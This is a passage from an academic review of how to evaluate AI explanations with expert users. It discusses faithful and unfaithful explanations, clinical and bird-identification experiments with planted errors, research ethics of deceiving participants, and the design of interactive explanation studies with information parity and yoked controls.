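The ruling also gives some support to the view that explanations are a means to an end. According to the court, the main purpose of this right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. Guo and colleagues' method can represent this as a decision in which the customer either challenges the refusal or accepts it, without knowing whether the agency made a mistake. A false explanation would then probably have little value, because it could lead her to challenge the wrong thing or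 nothing at all. On this reading, the random heatmap looked good only because the experiment measured a decision that hardly depended on the truth about the model.

This reply does not cover every case. Suppose the refusal was justified, and a false explanation would encourage the customer to save more than the true one would. If better decisions are all that matter, the agency should give her the false explanation. But under the ruling she could still demand the true one, because she does not have to show that a challenge would succeed.

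The method also averages over people. An explanation that misinforms one applicant in twenty could still have a positive behavioral value if it helps the other nineteen enough, but the twentieth applicant has the same right to an explanation as everyone else. Guo and colleagues could assign a large penalty to every false explanation, but they would then be assuming that people are entitled to the truth, not showing that the truth leads to better decisions. A court ruling cannot prove that this assumption is morally right, but evaluators who leave it out may approve an interface that breaks the law.

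A faithful explanation may not be enough either. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that people refused credit need a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. An applicant may learn that being 55 contributed 40% toward her rejection without learning whether the lender was entitled to consider her age. Górski is right that a feature attribution cannot answer that legal question. But a justification without a faithful explanation would be worse, since a lender could give a lawful reason for a decision that its model had made on other grounds. Górski's proposal avoids this problem by requiring both.

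The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not directly apply to a sonographer who considers a model's estimate and then makes her own. When experts use an interface, the quality of their decisions is still the most important result. But measuring it cannot replace a test of faithfulness, because experts often pass explanations on to others. A loan officer whose decisions improve with an unfaithful explanation may repeat it to an applicant as the reason for refusing the loan.

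## Showing experts wrong explanations on purpose

Experts rarely object to an explanation that looks right, so a study that relies on their objections will miss the unfaithful explanations that mislead them most. Researchers can test whether experts notice such explanations by mixing some in with faithful ones and comparing the decisions experts make after seeing each kind.

### Three things to vary

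An experiment that deliberately shows experts wrong explanations can vary whether the model's prediction is right, whether the explanation is faithful, and whether it looks sensible to an expert. Studies often let two of these change together, and it is easy to mistake an explanation of a wrong prediction for a wrong explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an explanation can faithfully give the reasons for an incorrect prediction, and that a convincing explanation can hide the real reasons.

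Suppose again that finding a in the hospital model records a scan on a portable machine. Staff scan a healthy patient on that machine only because the main scanner is broken. The patient also has the familiar warning sign c, which the model ignores. The model wrongly rates the patient's risk as high, at 0.6. A faithful explanation would name the portable machine, which gives the doctor a good reason to reject the prediction. If the explanation named c instead, it would be unfaithful and give the doctor a bad reason to accept the prediction. A study that counted both as "bad explanations" would average the results of an explanation that helps the doctor with those of one that misleads.

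The table shows how an expert should respond if they know the medicine and also know whether the explanation is faithful. Real participants don't know whether it is faithful, and the experiment measures how much this affects their responses.

| Explanation | When the prediction is right | When the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, looks sensible | Accept it | Reject it because of evidence the model missed or misjudged |
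| Faithful, looks senseless | Accept it only on other evidence, and report the model's reason | Reject it, and report the fault |
| Unfaithful, looks sensible | Accept it only on other evidence | Reject it on other evidence, however good the explanation sounds |
| Unfaithful, looks senseless | Accept it only on other evidence, and report the explanation | Reject it on other evidence, and report the explanation |

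Each effect then has its own comparison.

| Comparison, with everything else the same | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Right against wrong predictions | Whether experts can tell good advice from bad |
| Sensible against senseless explanations, all unfaithful | The effect of plausibility |
| Faithful against unfaithful explanations, all equally sensible | The effect of faithfulness |
| Any explanation against the same prediction alone | The total effect of that explanation |

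Experts may well make the same decisions whether the explanation they see is faithful or unfaithful. If both look equally sensible, an expert who sees only one of them for a given patient has little basis for telling which kind it is. The difference should appear when experts have to predict what the model will do with the next patient, so the study needs a forward simulation test as well as a record of decisions. If experts made the same decisions with both explanations but predicted the model's behavior less accurately after seeing the unfaithful one, that would mean it had misled them about the model without anyone noticing.

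To make an unfaithful explanation that looks sensible, the researcher can ask a doctor which findings would justify the prediction, then run a deletion test to check that the model does not use them. Before the main study, doctors who will not take part in it should rate the plausibility of all the explanations, to confirm that the faithful and unfaithful ones look equally plausible. Researchers should also check wrong advice. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, an experiment with simulated intensive care patients, three doctors designed six cases with safe or unsafe AI recommendations. Doctors who tried out the cases agreed with 93% of the safety ratings.

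Three cases for each of the eight combinations make 24, but half of the predictions would then be wrong, far more than most experts see at work. Adding 36 cases with right predictions lowers the error rate to 20%, but each expert then has to judge 60 cases. Most published experiments use only part of the design.

### Explanations that expose a faulty model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether a faithful explanation of a bad prediction would warn the expert. Their trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

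The first two cases came without AI. In the next six, everyone saw a model's predictions, and a randomly chosen half also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas behind them. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, with a heatmap that highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these heatmaps were obvious, since they showed a model relying entirely on parts of the image unrelated to the patient's illness.

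Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The 9.1-point fall in accuracy is the difference between working with an explained, biased model and working without AI. The biased predictions alone lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, so the fall is not evidence that the explanations did harm. Clinicians who also saw the heatmaps did slightly better than those who saw only the predictions, but the difference of 2.3 points (calculated before rounding the two falls) was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even the top of that interval would recover less than two thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions.

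The heatmaps also raised accuracy by about 1.5 points with the standard model, which had no planted fault to reveal. If they had alerted clinicians to the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased models than with the standard one. The fixed order of the cases weakens the comparisons with the no-AI condition, because practice or fatigue could have changed the clinicians' accuracy. It cannot explain the small difference between the two groups, because both saw the cases in the same order.

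Most of the harm from the biased predictions came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. Jabbour explains the heatmaps' failure by saying that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. Some may have taken a highlighted bone for a subtle sign of disease, while others may hardly have looked at the heatmap. Asking participants which area the model used, and whether that area matters for the diagnosis, would distinguish these cases. It would also identify clinicians who saw the fault but followed the model anyway.

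The trial used an online survey, and clinicians with real patients might be more careful or more rushed. Still, the heatmaps made the model's bad reasoning unusually clear, and the clinicians did not reliably act on that information. This is a problem for the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, which calls for explanations so that clinicians can review a model's reasoning.

### Explanations that support the wrong answer

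An explanation can also make a wrong answer look well founded. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician made five choices without AI and 12 with an AI recommendation; the recommendation was wrong in four of these 12. The recommendations came with no explanation, with a placebo stating that they were based on the patient's diagnostic codes, with four features of the patient's history, or with relevant prescribing rules.

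Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient, with 1 for the best choices, 0.5 for fair ones and 0 for the worst. The clinicians averaged 0.357 without AI.

| Explanation | Score with a right recommendation | Score with a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

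The main finding about explanations is that clinicians made significantly worse choices when wrong recommendations came with the four features than when they had no AI, scoring 0.262 against 0.357. That difference of 0.095 combines the harm from the recommendation with any harm from the explanation. Wrong recommendations without an explanation lowered the score to 0.298, so the features account for at most 0.036 of the fall, and the confidence intervals for the scores with and without the features overlap widely. The study is good evidence that wrong advice harms clinicians' choices and that these explanations did not prevent it, but weak evidence that the feature list made their choices worse.

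The researchers invented the recommendations, so there was no model for the explanations to describe. They told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model. This stopped a mistake in one case from affecting trust in the next, but it also meant clinicians couldn't learn how reliable the advice was the way they could with a tool they used every day.

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) used real predictions and real experts. In the study, 136 people identified birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. A bird identification test classified 83 of them as experts and 53 as non-experts. Each person saw 12 birds, three for each combination of right or wrong prediction and "correct" or "incorrect" explanation. The explanation was a written description of the bird for some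 participants and three similar photographs for others.

Here an "incorrect" explanation is one that does not fit the predicted species. A description might mention a gray head that the species lacks, or at least two of the photographs might show other species. Such an explanation is implausible, at least to someone who knows birds, but it may still be faithful. The researchers found the photographs by comparing features that a computer had extracted from the images, so a mixed set could faithfully show that the system had confused several species.

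Experts who had identified a bird correctly before seeing a wrong prediction were misled more often when the explanation was coherent. They kept their correct answer only 29% of the time when the photographs all showed the predicted species, compared with 57% when the photographs did not fit the prediction.

Part of this difference may exist simply because some of the muddled explanations showed experts the correct species. According to the paper, only 40% of the muddled explanations for wrong predictions were inconsistent with the bird in the original photograph. In the rest, the examples could have shown experts that their first answer was right. For instance, one misidentified Tennessee warbler came with three pictures of Tennessee warblers. An expert who recognized them could identify the bird without judging the AI's reasoning.

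Muddled photographs did harm when the AI was right. Non-experts who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 26 points less often than they did with fitting photographs. For experts the difference was 16 points and less certain (p = 0.10). Morrison and colleagues combine the two kinds of change into a single measure of deception:

Deception = √[(difference in following right advice)² + (difference in resisting wrong advice)²]

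For experts this gives √(0.16² + 0.28²) = 0.32, higher than the 0.26 for non-experts. But squaring removes the direction of each change. The larger part of the experts' figure comes from cases where experts made better decisions after seeing the "incorrect" photographs, so the higher value does not mean that incorrect explanations deceived experts more. Reporting the two differences separately is more informative.

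The bird study also varied how assertive the explanations sounded, from "might be" to "definitely", and found no significant effect on reliance. In May 2026, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues went further by varying how persuasive the explanations were. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, they gave 320 people predictions from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o about whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a threshold. Each group saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation written by the same model.

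Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reliance on the AI did, but the neutral explanation increased it most clearly. The extremely persuasive explanation had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. In an exploratory analysis, people with explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, which may explain why greater reliance did not improve accuracy. About 30% of people who saw only the prediction and 31% of those who saw a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive groups, though this difference was not significant.

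The neutral explanation is more worrying for an evaluator because removing words like "definitely" from an interface will not stop a fluent paragraph from increasing reliance on wrong answers. However, the participants were members of the public, and the researchers did not test whether the explanations were faithful. They called the explanations "good-faith" because they matched the AI's predictions, but an explanation can match a prediction without being faithful.

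### Explanations that do not describe the model

Fewer experiments have changed faithfulness itself. An early one, reported in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), had people label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then label them again with a classifier's help. Depending on the condition, the classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time and highlighted four words that drove its decision, four random words, or none. When the researchers checked the highlights by giving the classifier only those words, it reached its original decision at least 97% of the time from the faithful highlights and 72% to 77% of the time from the random ones.

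With the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered people's reported trust from 2.6 to 2.2, while faithful highlights left it at 2.6. So people noticed something was wrong, at least when the classifier also made visible mistakes. With the 97% classifier, both kinds of highlights lowered reported trust from 3.0 to 2.7.

The researchers also counted how often people gave up a correct label to follow the classifier into a mistake. With the 97% classifier, this happened in 36% of the possible cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. The people who saw no highlights had reported the most trust, but they were the least likely to follow the classifier's errors. These percentages are imprecise, since each condition had about 32 people and the 97% classifier gave each of them only one chance to make this mistake. They do suggest that a faithful explanation can lead people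 into an error, presumably because highlighting the words behind a decision makes it more convincing.

The random highlights were usually both unfaithful and meaningless, so this experiment cannot show which property people reacted to. Papenmeier and colleagues say future work should test explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful, the combination that matters most with experts.

An explanation can closely match a model's outputs without revealing its biases. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed domain experts misleading explanations of a problematic model, which led the experts to trust the model. This shows that neither subject knowledge nor a high fidelity score reliably protects against an explanation that leaves out the feature an expert would object to. The result concerns trust, so it does not establish how many bad decisions would have followed.

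Unfaithful explanations are more obviously harmful when people have to predict the model's decisions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an online experiment in which people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. Those who trained with maps of the visually striking parts of each image, which contained no information about the classifier, did worse than people who had no explanation. Random heatmaps had raised accuracy in the hotel review experiment, but there people had to judge the reviews rather than predict the model's decisions.

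An explanation can also be partly right. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted line charts into two classes. The researchers had built the AI's rule, so they knew which stretch of each chart determined the answer. They showed each of four groups a highlighted region that overlapped with that stretch by a different amount: 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. The charts had no real-world meaning, so participants could not rely on subject knowledge.

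People predicted the AI less accurately at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, but 55% was no worse than 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Lower correctness reduced the number of people who worked out the AI's behavior at all, rather than making everyone slightly worse, and many failed to work it out even with perfect highlights. An average score would not show this split, so evaluators should also report how many experts pass the test.

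People's ratings of their experience correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, so a questionnaire is least informative when the explanation is flawed, which is when an evaluator most needs a warning. Some people also predicted the AI's outputs well but described the wrong rule when asked what it used. Evaluators who measure forward simulation should therefore also ask people an open-ended question about the model's reasons.

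The levels can't be used to set a safe threshold for other interfaces. An 85% overlap with a known region is not the same as a score of 0.85 on a deletion test, and an explanation that misses 15% of an X-ray finding might miss the only part that matters.

### When expertise protects and when it does not

The studies so far leave a gap, which is easiest to see side by side.

| Experiment | Participants | Did the explanations describe the model? |
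|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians | Yes, as the researchers intended |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Clinicians | There was no model |
| Morrison and colleagues | Bird experts and non-experts | Not tested |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Domain experts | Misleading by design |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | General public | Faithful or random |
| Baer and colleagues | General public | Four exact levels |
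| Marusich and colleagues | General public | Not tested |

The two experiments that compared faithful explanations with less faithful ones tested members of the public. The experiments with experts mostly varied something else, so the evidence on how well expertise protects against unfaithful explanations is partly indirect.

Expertise helps most clearly when people can do the task without the AI, because they can fall back on their own answer when an explanation is bad. The published gains in the bird study imply that experts identified 46% to 48% of the birds unaided and 55% to 57% with help from an AI that was right half the time. Non-experts identified 6% to 8% unaided and 43% to 46% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. Experts stayed ahead of the AI even when the explanations were incorrect, but non-experts' accuracy fell from 49% with correct explanatory photographs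 to 37% with incorrect ones.

The study's non-experts gave only about 46 correct first answers in total, and fewer still on birds that the AI got wrong. The finding that explanations made no significant difference to how well non-experts resisted wrong advice is therefore based on only a few cases.

The clinicians in the respiratory failure trial were good at the task, with 73% accuracy on their own, but their accuracy still fell by 11 points with the biased models. One possible reason is the form of the warning. An ornithologist can see that a photograph shows the wrong bird, but a clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to know that the highlight marks what the model used, and then conclude that the model is at fault. Drawing that conclusion requires knowledge of models as well as of medicine. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, but researchers could easily test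 it by giving some clinicians a plain sentence such as "This prediction is based on the patient's bones, not the lungs."

Familiarity with machine learning does not clearly help either. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all. This does not look like healthy skepticism, because two thirds of the recommendations were right, and clinicians with greater familiarity tended to choose less accurately and feel more confident. The 5% is also suspiciously close to the roughly 4% expected from picking at random among 24 drugs. The researchers recruited through social media over two days, and a fifth of the sample claimed extreme familiarity, so careless answers may explain some of the pattern.

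Experts and non-experts can also read the same kind of explanation differently. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 people example-based explanations of a system that recognized handwritten digits, which were either familiar or from the Indian script Kannada. Familiarity changed how long people took and how correct and helpful they found the system, and these effects depended on whether the classification was right. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that in medicine, technical vocabulary may convince a patient while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning behind it. Plausibility ratings from the public are therefore a poor guide to what will convince a doctor.

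Experts may also defer to an AI for reasons that have little to do with the content of its explanation. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step text makes a system appear to reason, but that people defer to it only if they also believe it knows more than they do. The argument is conceptual, and the paper includes no experiment. If it is right, specialists should be harder to mislead on routine cases than on the difficult ones, where hospitals most want AI support. Evaluators could test this by planting errors in the explanations for both kinds of case.

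Domain experts are least able to detect an unfaithful explanation when it agrees with what they already know. When the hospital's interface names warning sign c, a cardiologist may trust the explanation more than a layperson would because it matches the textbook. The cardiologist can still reject the prediction if the patient's other findings contradict it, but cannot tell from the explanation that the model never used c.

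### Deceiving professionals

Planting errors means keeping something from participants, and studies differ in how much. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, researchers told 50 physicians that the study was about how AI affects clinical decisions, but not that it also tested whether the patient's race and sex made a difference. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), researchers told participants that all the answers and explanations came from AI, although people had written some of them. They did this so that beliefs about the source would not affect the ratings. A false statement needs a stronger justification than an omission, because participants relied on it when they agreed to take part.

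Researchers can often run these studies without telling participants anything false. They can tell clinicians that some predictions will be wrong without saying which, since clinicians should know this about any model. It is harder to warn them that some explanations do not describe the model, because few interfaces carry such a warning and it would make participants more suspicious than they are at work. The study would then overestimate how well experts catch unfaithful explanations. As a compromise, researchers can say in the consent form that they are withholding some details about the AI until the end of the study. They can also warn only half the participants, which lets them measure the warning's effect.

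Debriefing has to correct any false beliefs the study created. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* describes a pilot study in which general practitioners judged images of skin lesions with right and wrong AI diagnoses. Afterward, the researchers emailed each doctor to explain the study's purpose and to say that the pairings of lesions and diagnoses had not always been accurate. A general statement like this is a minimum, because a doctor who remembers a lesion with the wrong diagnosis needs to know which lesion it was.

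Some evidence suggests that the damage from wrong explanations can last beyond the task. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Philipp Spitzer's team in which people classified architectural styles with AI help. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task when they later worked without the AI. In medicine, what participants wrongly learn could be dangerous. One wrong recommendation in the antidepressant study was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs. Before each participant leaves, researchers should go through every planted error, give the right answer and the reason for it, and ask a question or two to check that the correction worked.

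If the hospital already uses the model, participants also need to know which explanations the researchers altered. Otherwise they may stop trusting a sound tool or go on believing a false account of how it works. Doctors who followed planted advice may worry that it reflects badly on them, so the researchers should keep individual results from employers and let participants withdraw their data once they know the study's true purpose. Researchers should plant errors only in simulated or past cases, where a doctor who accepts one cannot harm a patient.

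## Finding out what interaction itself adds

An expert who doubts an explanation can test it if the interface lets them change an input and rerun the model. This is a good reason to expect interactive explanations to work better than static ones, and several studies have compared the two. But the interactive version usually also shows more information, so a better result does not prove that interaction helped.

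Suppose one group of clinicians sees the SHAP chart from the first hospital model for the patient with all three findings. The chart does not show what the risk would be without finding a. A second group sees the same chart but also gets a switch for each finding, so they can turn off a and see that the risk is 0.4. The second group will do better on questions about changed inputs, but so would a group given a printed table of the model's outputs for all eight combinations of findings.

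Information parity means that all the compared interfaces give access to the same information. If the group with switches still does better than the group with the table, the benefit comes from interaction. If the two groups do equally well, the hospital can use the table, which is cheaper to build and quicker to read.

### Types of interaction

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 studies of interactive explanations and sorted the techniques into three types. Each type needs a different control.

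| Type | What people do | What the static group should get |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | Filter, reorder or open parts of an explanation | All the same content on one page |
| Mutable | Change an input or a setting and see a new result | The same results, chosen by someone else |
| Dialogic | Ask questions and read the answers | The questions and answers from someone else's conversation |

Parity is easiest to arrange for the selective type, because the content exists before anyone clicks. With the other two types, people create the content as they go, so the researcher does not know what to show the static group until somebody has used the interface.

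People can also react differently to each type. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations for computer vision, participants liked filters and overlays, which leave the explanation unchanged. Editing the image overwhelmed them because several parts of the explanation could change at once. However, static explanations based on visual concepts confused 16 people, and editing the image and watching the result helped six reach a more accurate reading. The practitioners in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) strongly wanted dialogue, but their preference isn't evidence that it helps.

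Across the 48 studies, people found interactive explanations more useful. People working with AI performed better when the explanations were interactive, but they took longer. Findings on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted.

### Comparisons without parity

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, found one of the clearest benefits of interaction. They asked 199 people online to work out how an algorithm used 15 attributes to rate graduate school applicants. Some interfaces showed how the attributes added up to the decision, and others hid this. The test had 12 questions, some about attributes whose names were concealed so that people could not answer from general knowledge.

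| Interface | Correct answers | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | – |
| Static, calculation hidden | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Static, calculation shown | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Interactive, calculation hidden | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Interactive, calculation shown | 7.5 | 7.1 |

The paper reports that interaction added about two correct answers and 4.75 minutes. Its regression appears to count the people who saw only the list as users of a static interface, which exaggerates the gain. Comparing each interactive interface with its own static version gives 1.8 and 1.5 more correct answers, and a little over four extra minutes.

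The interactive groups also had far more to learn from. When the calculation was hidden, static users could browse 20 fixed profiles, which differed in many attributes at once. Interactive users could change one attribute, hold the other 14 fixed and see the new decision. Cheng and colleagues describe the time they measured as spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions", which suggests the interface may have stayed open during the quiz. If so, an interactive user could have entered the applicant from a question and copied the answer, much as people can read the model's output off a LIME display.

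Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, found no gain in understanding from interaction, even though the interactive version showed more information than the static one. They gave 80 people SHAP explanations of a car insurance price. Half could reorder the features and see how the price would change with other values, such as a different car. Separately, half got background information on how the system worked and why insurers use each feature.

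| | Without exploration | With exploration |
|---|---|---|
| No background information | 14.4 | 14.3 |
| Background information | 15.9 | 15.1 |

The scores are correct answers out of 22. Exploration did make people more satisfied. But the test may have missed some of what they learned, because it asked which features affected the price, in which direction, and whether they would affect another customer differently. Someone could answer most of these questions without looking at any alternative prices.

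Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether interaction improves decisions made with an AI's help. People predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Those who could edit the case and see the AI's new prediction were no more accurate than those who could not. In the tasks about defendants, they were more likely to find the AI's help useful, but an exploratory analysis found that they were also more likely to fixate on features such as age and race, less likely to identify the most important features, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that interaction may reinforce existing biases, which could happen if people mainly test the inputs they already suspect.

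The three results don't strictly conflict, because Cheng and colleagues tested knowledge of the model, Bove and colleagues mostly tested knowledge of the explanation, and Liu and colleagues tested decisions. They show that satisfaction and perceived usefulness can rise without any of these improving.

### Who controls the settings

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tried to separate control from information. The 64 participants were students of technical subjects, and most knew little or nothing about explainable AI. They had 30 minutes to work out how a model used five inputs, labeled A to E, to predict an outcome, F. Only A, B and C affected F. The letters had no meaning, so the students could not rely on beliefs about the real world.

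Students chose one of ten cases and clicked a button to get ten counterfactuals. The program searched for changes that reversed the prediction at the lowest cost:

Cost = sum over all inputs of (weight × size of the change / range of the input)

Raising an input's weight penalizes changes to it more heavily, so fewer counterfactuals will change it. The program could also exclude an input so that it never changed. One group had equal weights and no exclusions throughout. For a second group, the computer picked new weights at random with every click and gave each input a 15% chance of exclusion. The third group set the weights and exclusions with sliders. Everyone could generate as many sets of counterfactuals as they liked.

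| | Fixed settings | Random settings | Own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding test (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Rating of own understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Cases selected plus sets generated | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

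Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings and were the most frustrated, but they did not understand the model any better. Satisfaction did not differ significantly either. The random settings did not produce the best understanding, although Kölmel and colleagues had expected them to, since students would see varied counterfactuals without operating the controls.

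With 21 or 22 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of sliders compared with fixed settings runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.6 points better. The gains Cheng and colleagues found would be 1.3 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. The two tests are different, but a gain that large from control alone seems unlikely in this task.

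The groups also did not see the same information. Judging by the averages, students with fixed settings generated roughly 30 sets of counterfactuals, while those in each of the other groups generated more than 70, though all of them could request unlimited sets. The fixed group never saw what happened when the program excluded an input. These differences should have helped the students with sliders, so they cannot explain why those students did no better. A more likely reason is that the model was too simple. Kölmel and colleagues note that scores were high in every group, which left less room for control to help.

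They also suggest that the fixed group rated its own understanding higher because of the illusion of explanatory depth. But that group did as well on the test as the others. The sliders may instead have led people to underrate what they had learned.

### Finding faults in explanations

*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) tested interaction with people closer to the intended users. The tool helps AI practitioners look through thousands of written explanations from a model that answers questions about images. Each explanation has three automated quality scores, including the share of its visual claims that the image supports. The 16 participants, 12 of them PhD students, spent ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-style display, looking for faulty explanations or doubtful scores. Both displays showed the same types of information, and the order of use varied between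 participants.

Participants flagged 2.44 examples on average with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet (p = 0.04). They rated their understanding of the explanations' quality higher with ExCritique, while usability and workload scores were similar. Nobody checked whether the flagged examples had faults, so the count may include false alarms. ExCritique had ready-made filters for explanations with suspicious combinations of scores, such as those that mention many relevant objects but make claims the image does not support. These filters are advice on where to look, so a fairer test of free exploration would print the same advice next to the spreadsheet.

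Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, reported larger effects. They showed 125 undergraduates step-by-step solutions to school math problems. Each student judged ten solutions in one format, and nine of the ten contained a planted error.

| | Plain text | Interactive text | Interactive pseudocode | Interactive diagram |
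|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the solution correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Found the wrong step | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per question | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

A student who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly, more than any group did, so finding the wrong step is the better measure. All three interactive formats did significantly better on it than plain text. No format differed significantly from another in time, although the abstract describes the interactive formats as faster. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a copying mistake.

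The interactive formats let students move through the solution with buttons, but they also added a summary of the problem, matching colors for each quantity and a layout with the problem beside the solution. Any of these could have helped without the buttons. Comparing the interactive formats with a static page that has the same summary, colors and layout would show how much the buttons contributed.

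This experiment tested whether people could check an argument, not whether they could learn what drove the model's answer. Suppose a problem asks how many eggs remain if a shop has four boxes of 12 and six eggs break. A model could recall 42 from a similar problem and then write "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 6 = 42", which is a valid solution. A student who checks each step learns that the answer is right, but not how the model reached it. The experiment had no such process to discover, because the researchers had a language model write the solutions, with errors where they wanted them.

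The same limit applies to ExCritique, where the model wrote its explanation after answering. A valid argument is enough for a student checking homework, but an auditor who wants to know whether an applicant's postcode affected a refusal needs a faithful explanation, which a better display of the argument will not provide.

### What logs of clicks and time can show

Researchers can use logs to check whether people used the controls. Bove and colleagues checked screen recordings and excluded nine people who answered the questions without interacting with the interface. This makes sense if the goal is to learn how exploration affects people who explore. But people who never click may also be less motivated, and removing more of them from some groups than from others would make the groups less comparable. Researchers should therefore also report the results with everyone included.

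Logs can also show whether parity held in practice, as the counts of counterfactual sets did for Kölmel and colleagues. For a what-if control, a useful count is the number of edits that changed only one input, because a clinician who turns off inputs a and b together and sees the risk fall from 0.9 to 0.1 can't tell how much each contributed.

Time and clicks are harder to interpret. Students with random settings spent more than twice as long on each case as those with sliders. Kölmel and colleagues suggest the first group was looking for a nonexistent pattern in the settings. Students with sliders excluded inputs about a third of the time. The researchers read this as an attempt to simplify the task, but the students could equally have been testing whether an input mattered.

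A correlation between exploring more and understanding more would not show that exploring helped, because curious or able people may do both.

### Replaying one person's views to another

The most direct way to achieve parity for mutable explanations is to pair participants. The first person explores freely while the software records every input, setting and result. The second sees the same results in the same order but cannot change anything. Psychologists call this a yoked control. If a third group gets the ordinary static explanation, the researcher can split the total gain in two:

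Interactive − static = (replay − static) + (interactive − replay)

The difference between the static and replay groups shows the value of the extra information, and the difference between the replay and interactive groups shows the value of choosing it. If the static group answers 55% of questions correctly, the replay group 68% and the interactive group 70%, then 13 of the 15 points gained come from the information and 2 from choosing it.

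The random settings in the counterfactual study came close to this design, but nobody had chosen the counterfactuals those students saw. A replay preserves a user's choices, including any sensible sequence of tests.

The researcher has to decide who sets the pace. Playing the views at the first person's speed equalizes time but may rush the second person. Letting the second person page through at their own speed is more like reading a report, and the researcher can then record any difference in time as an outcome. The second person also won't know why the first chose each view. Adding a note such as "checking whether c matters" would help, but it would give the replay group information the first person never had to read. Since both members of a pair see the same material, the analysis should compare them with each other.

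With few experts, each can both explore the interface and watch replays. One clinician explores cases 1 to 10 and another explores cases 11 to 20, and then each watches a replay of what the other viewed. Because everyone would watch replays second, practice could make replays look better than they are. To avoid this, half of the clinicians can start with recordings from a pilot study.

### Experts who arrive with something to test

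Most of these studies used lay people or students. Kölmel and colleagues deliberately removed any meaning from the inputs, which made the test cleaner but left students with nothing in particular to check. The researchers acknowledge that people may need hypotheses to make good use of the controls.

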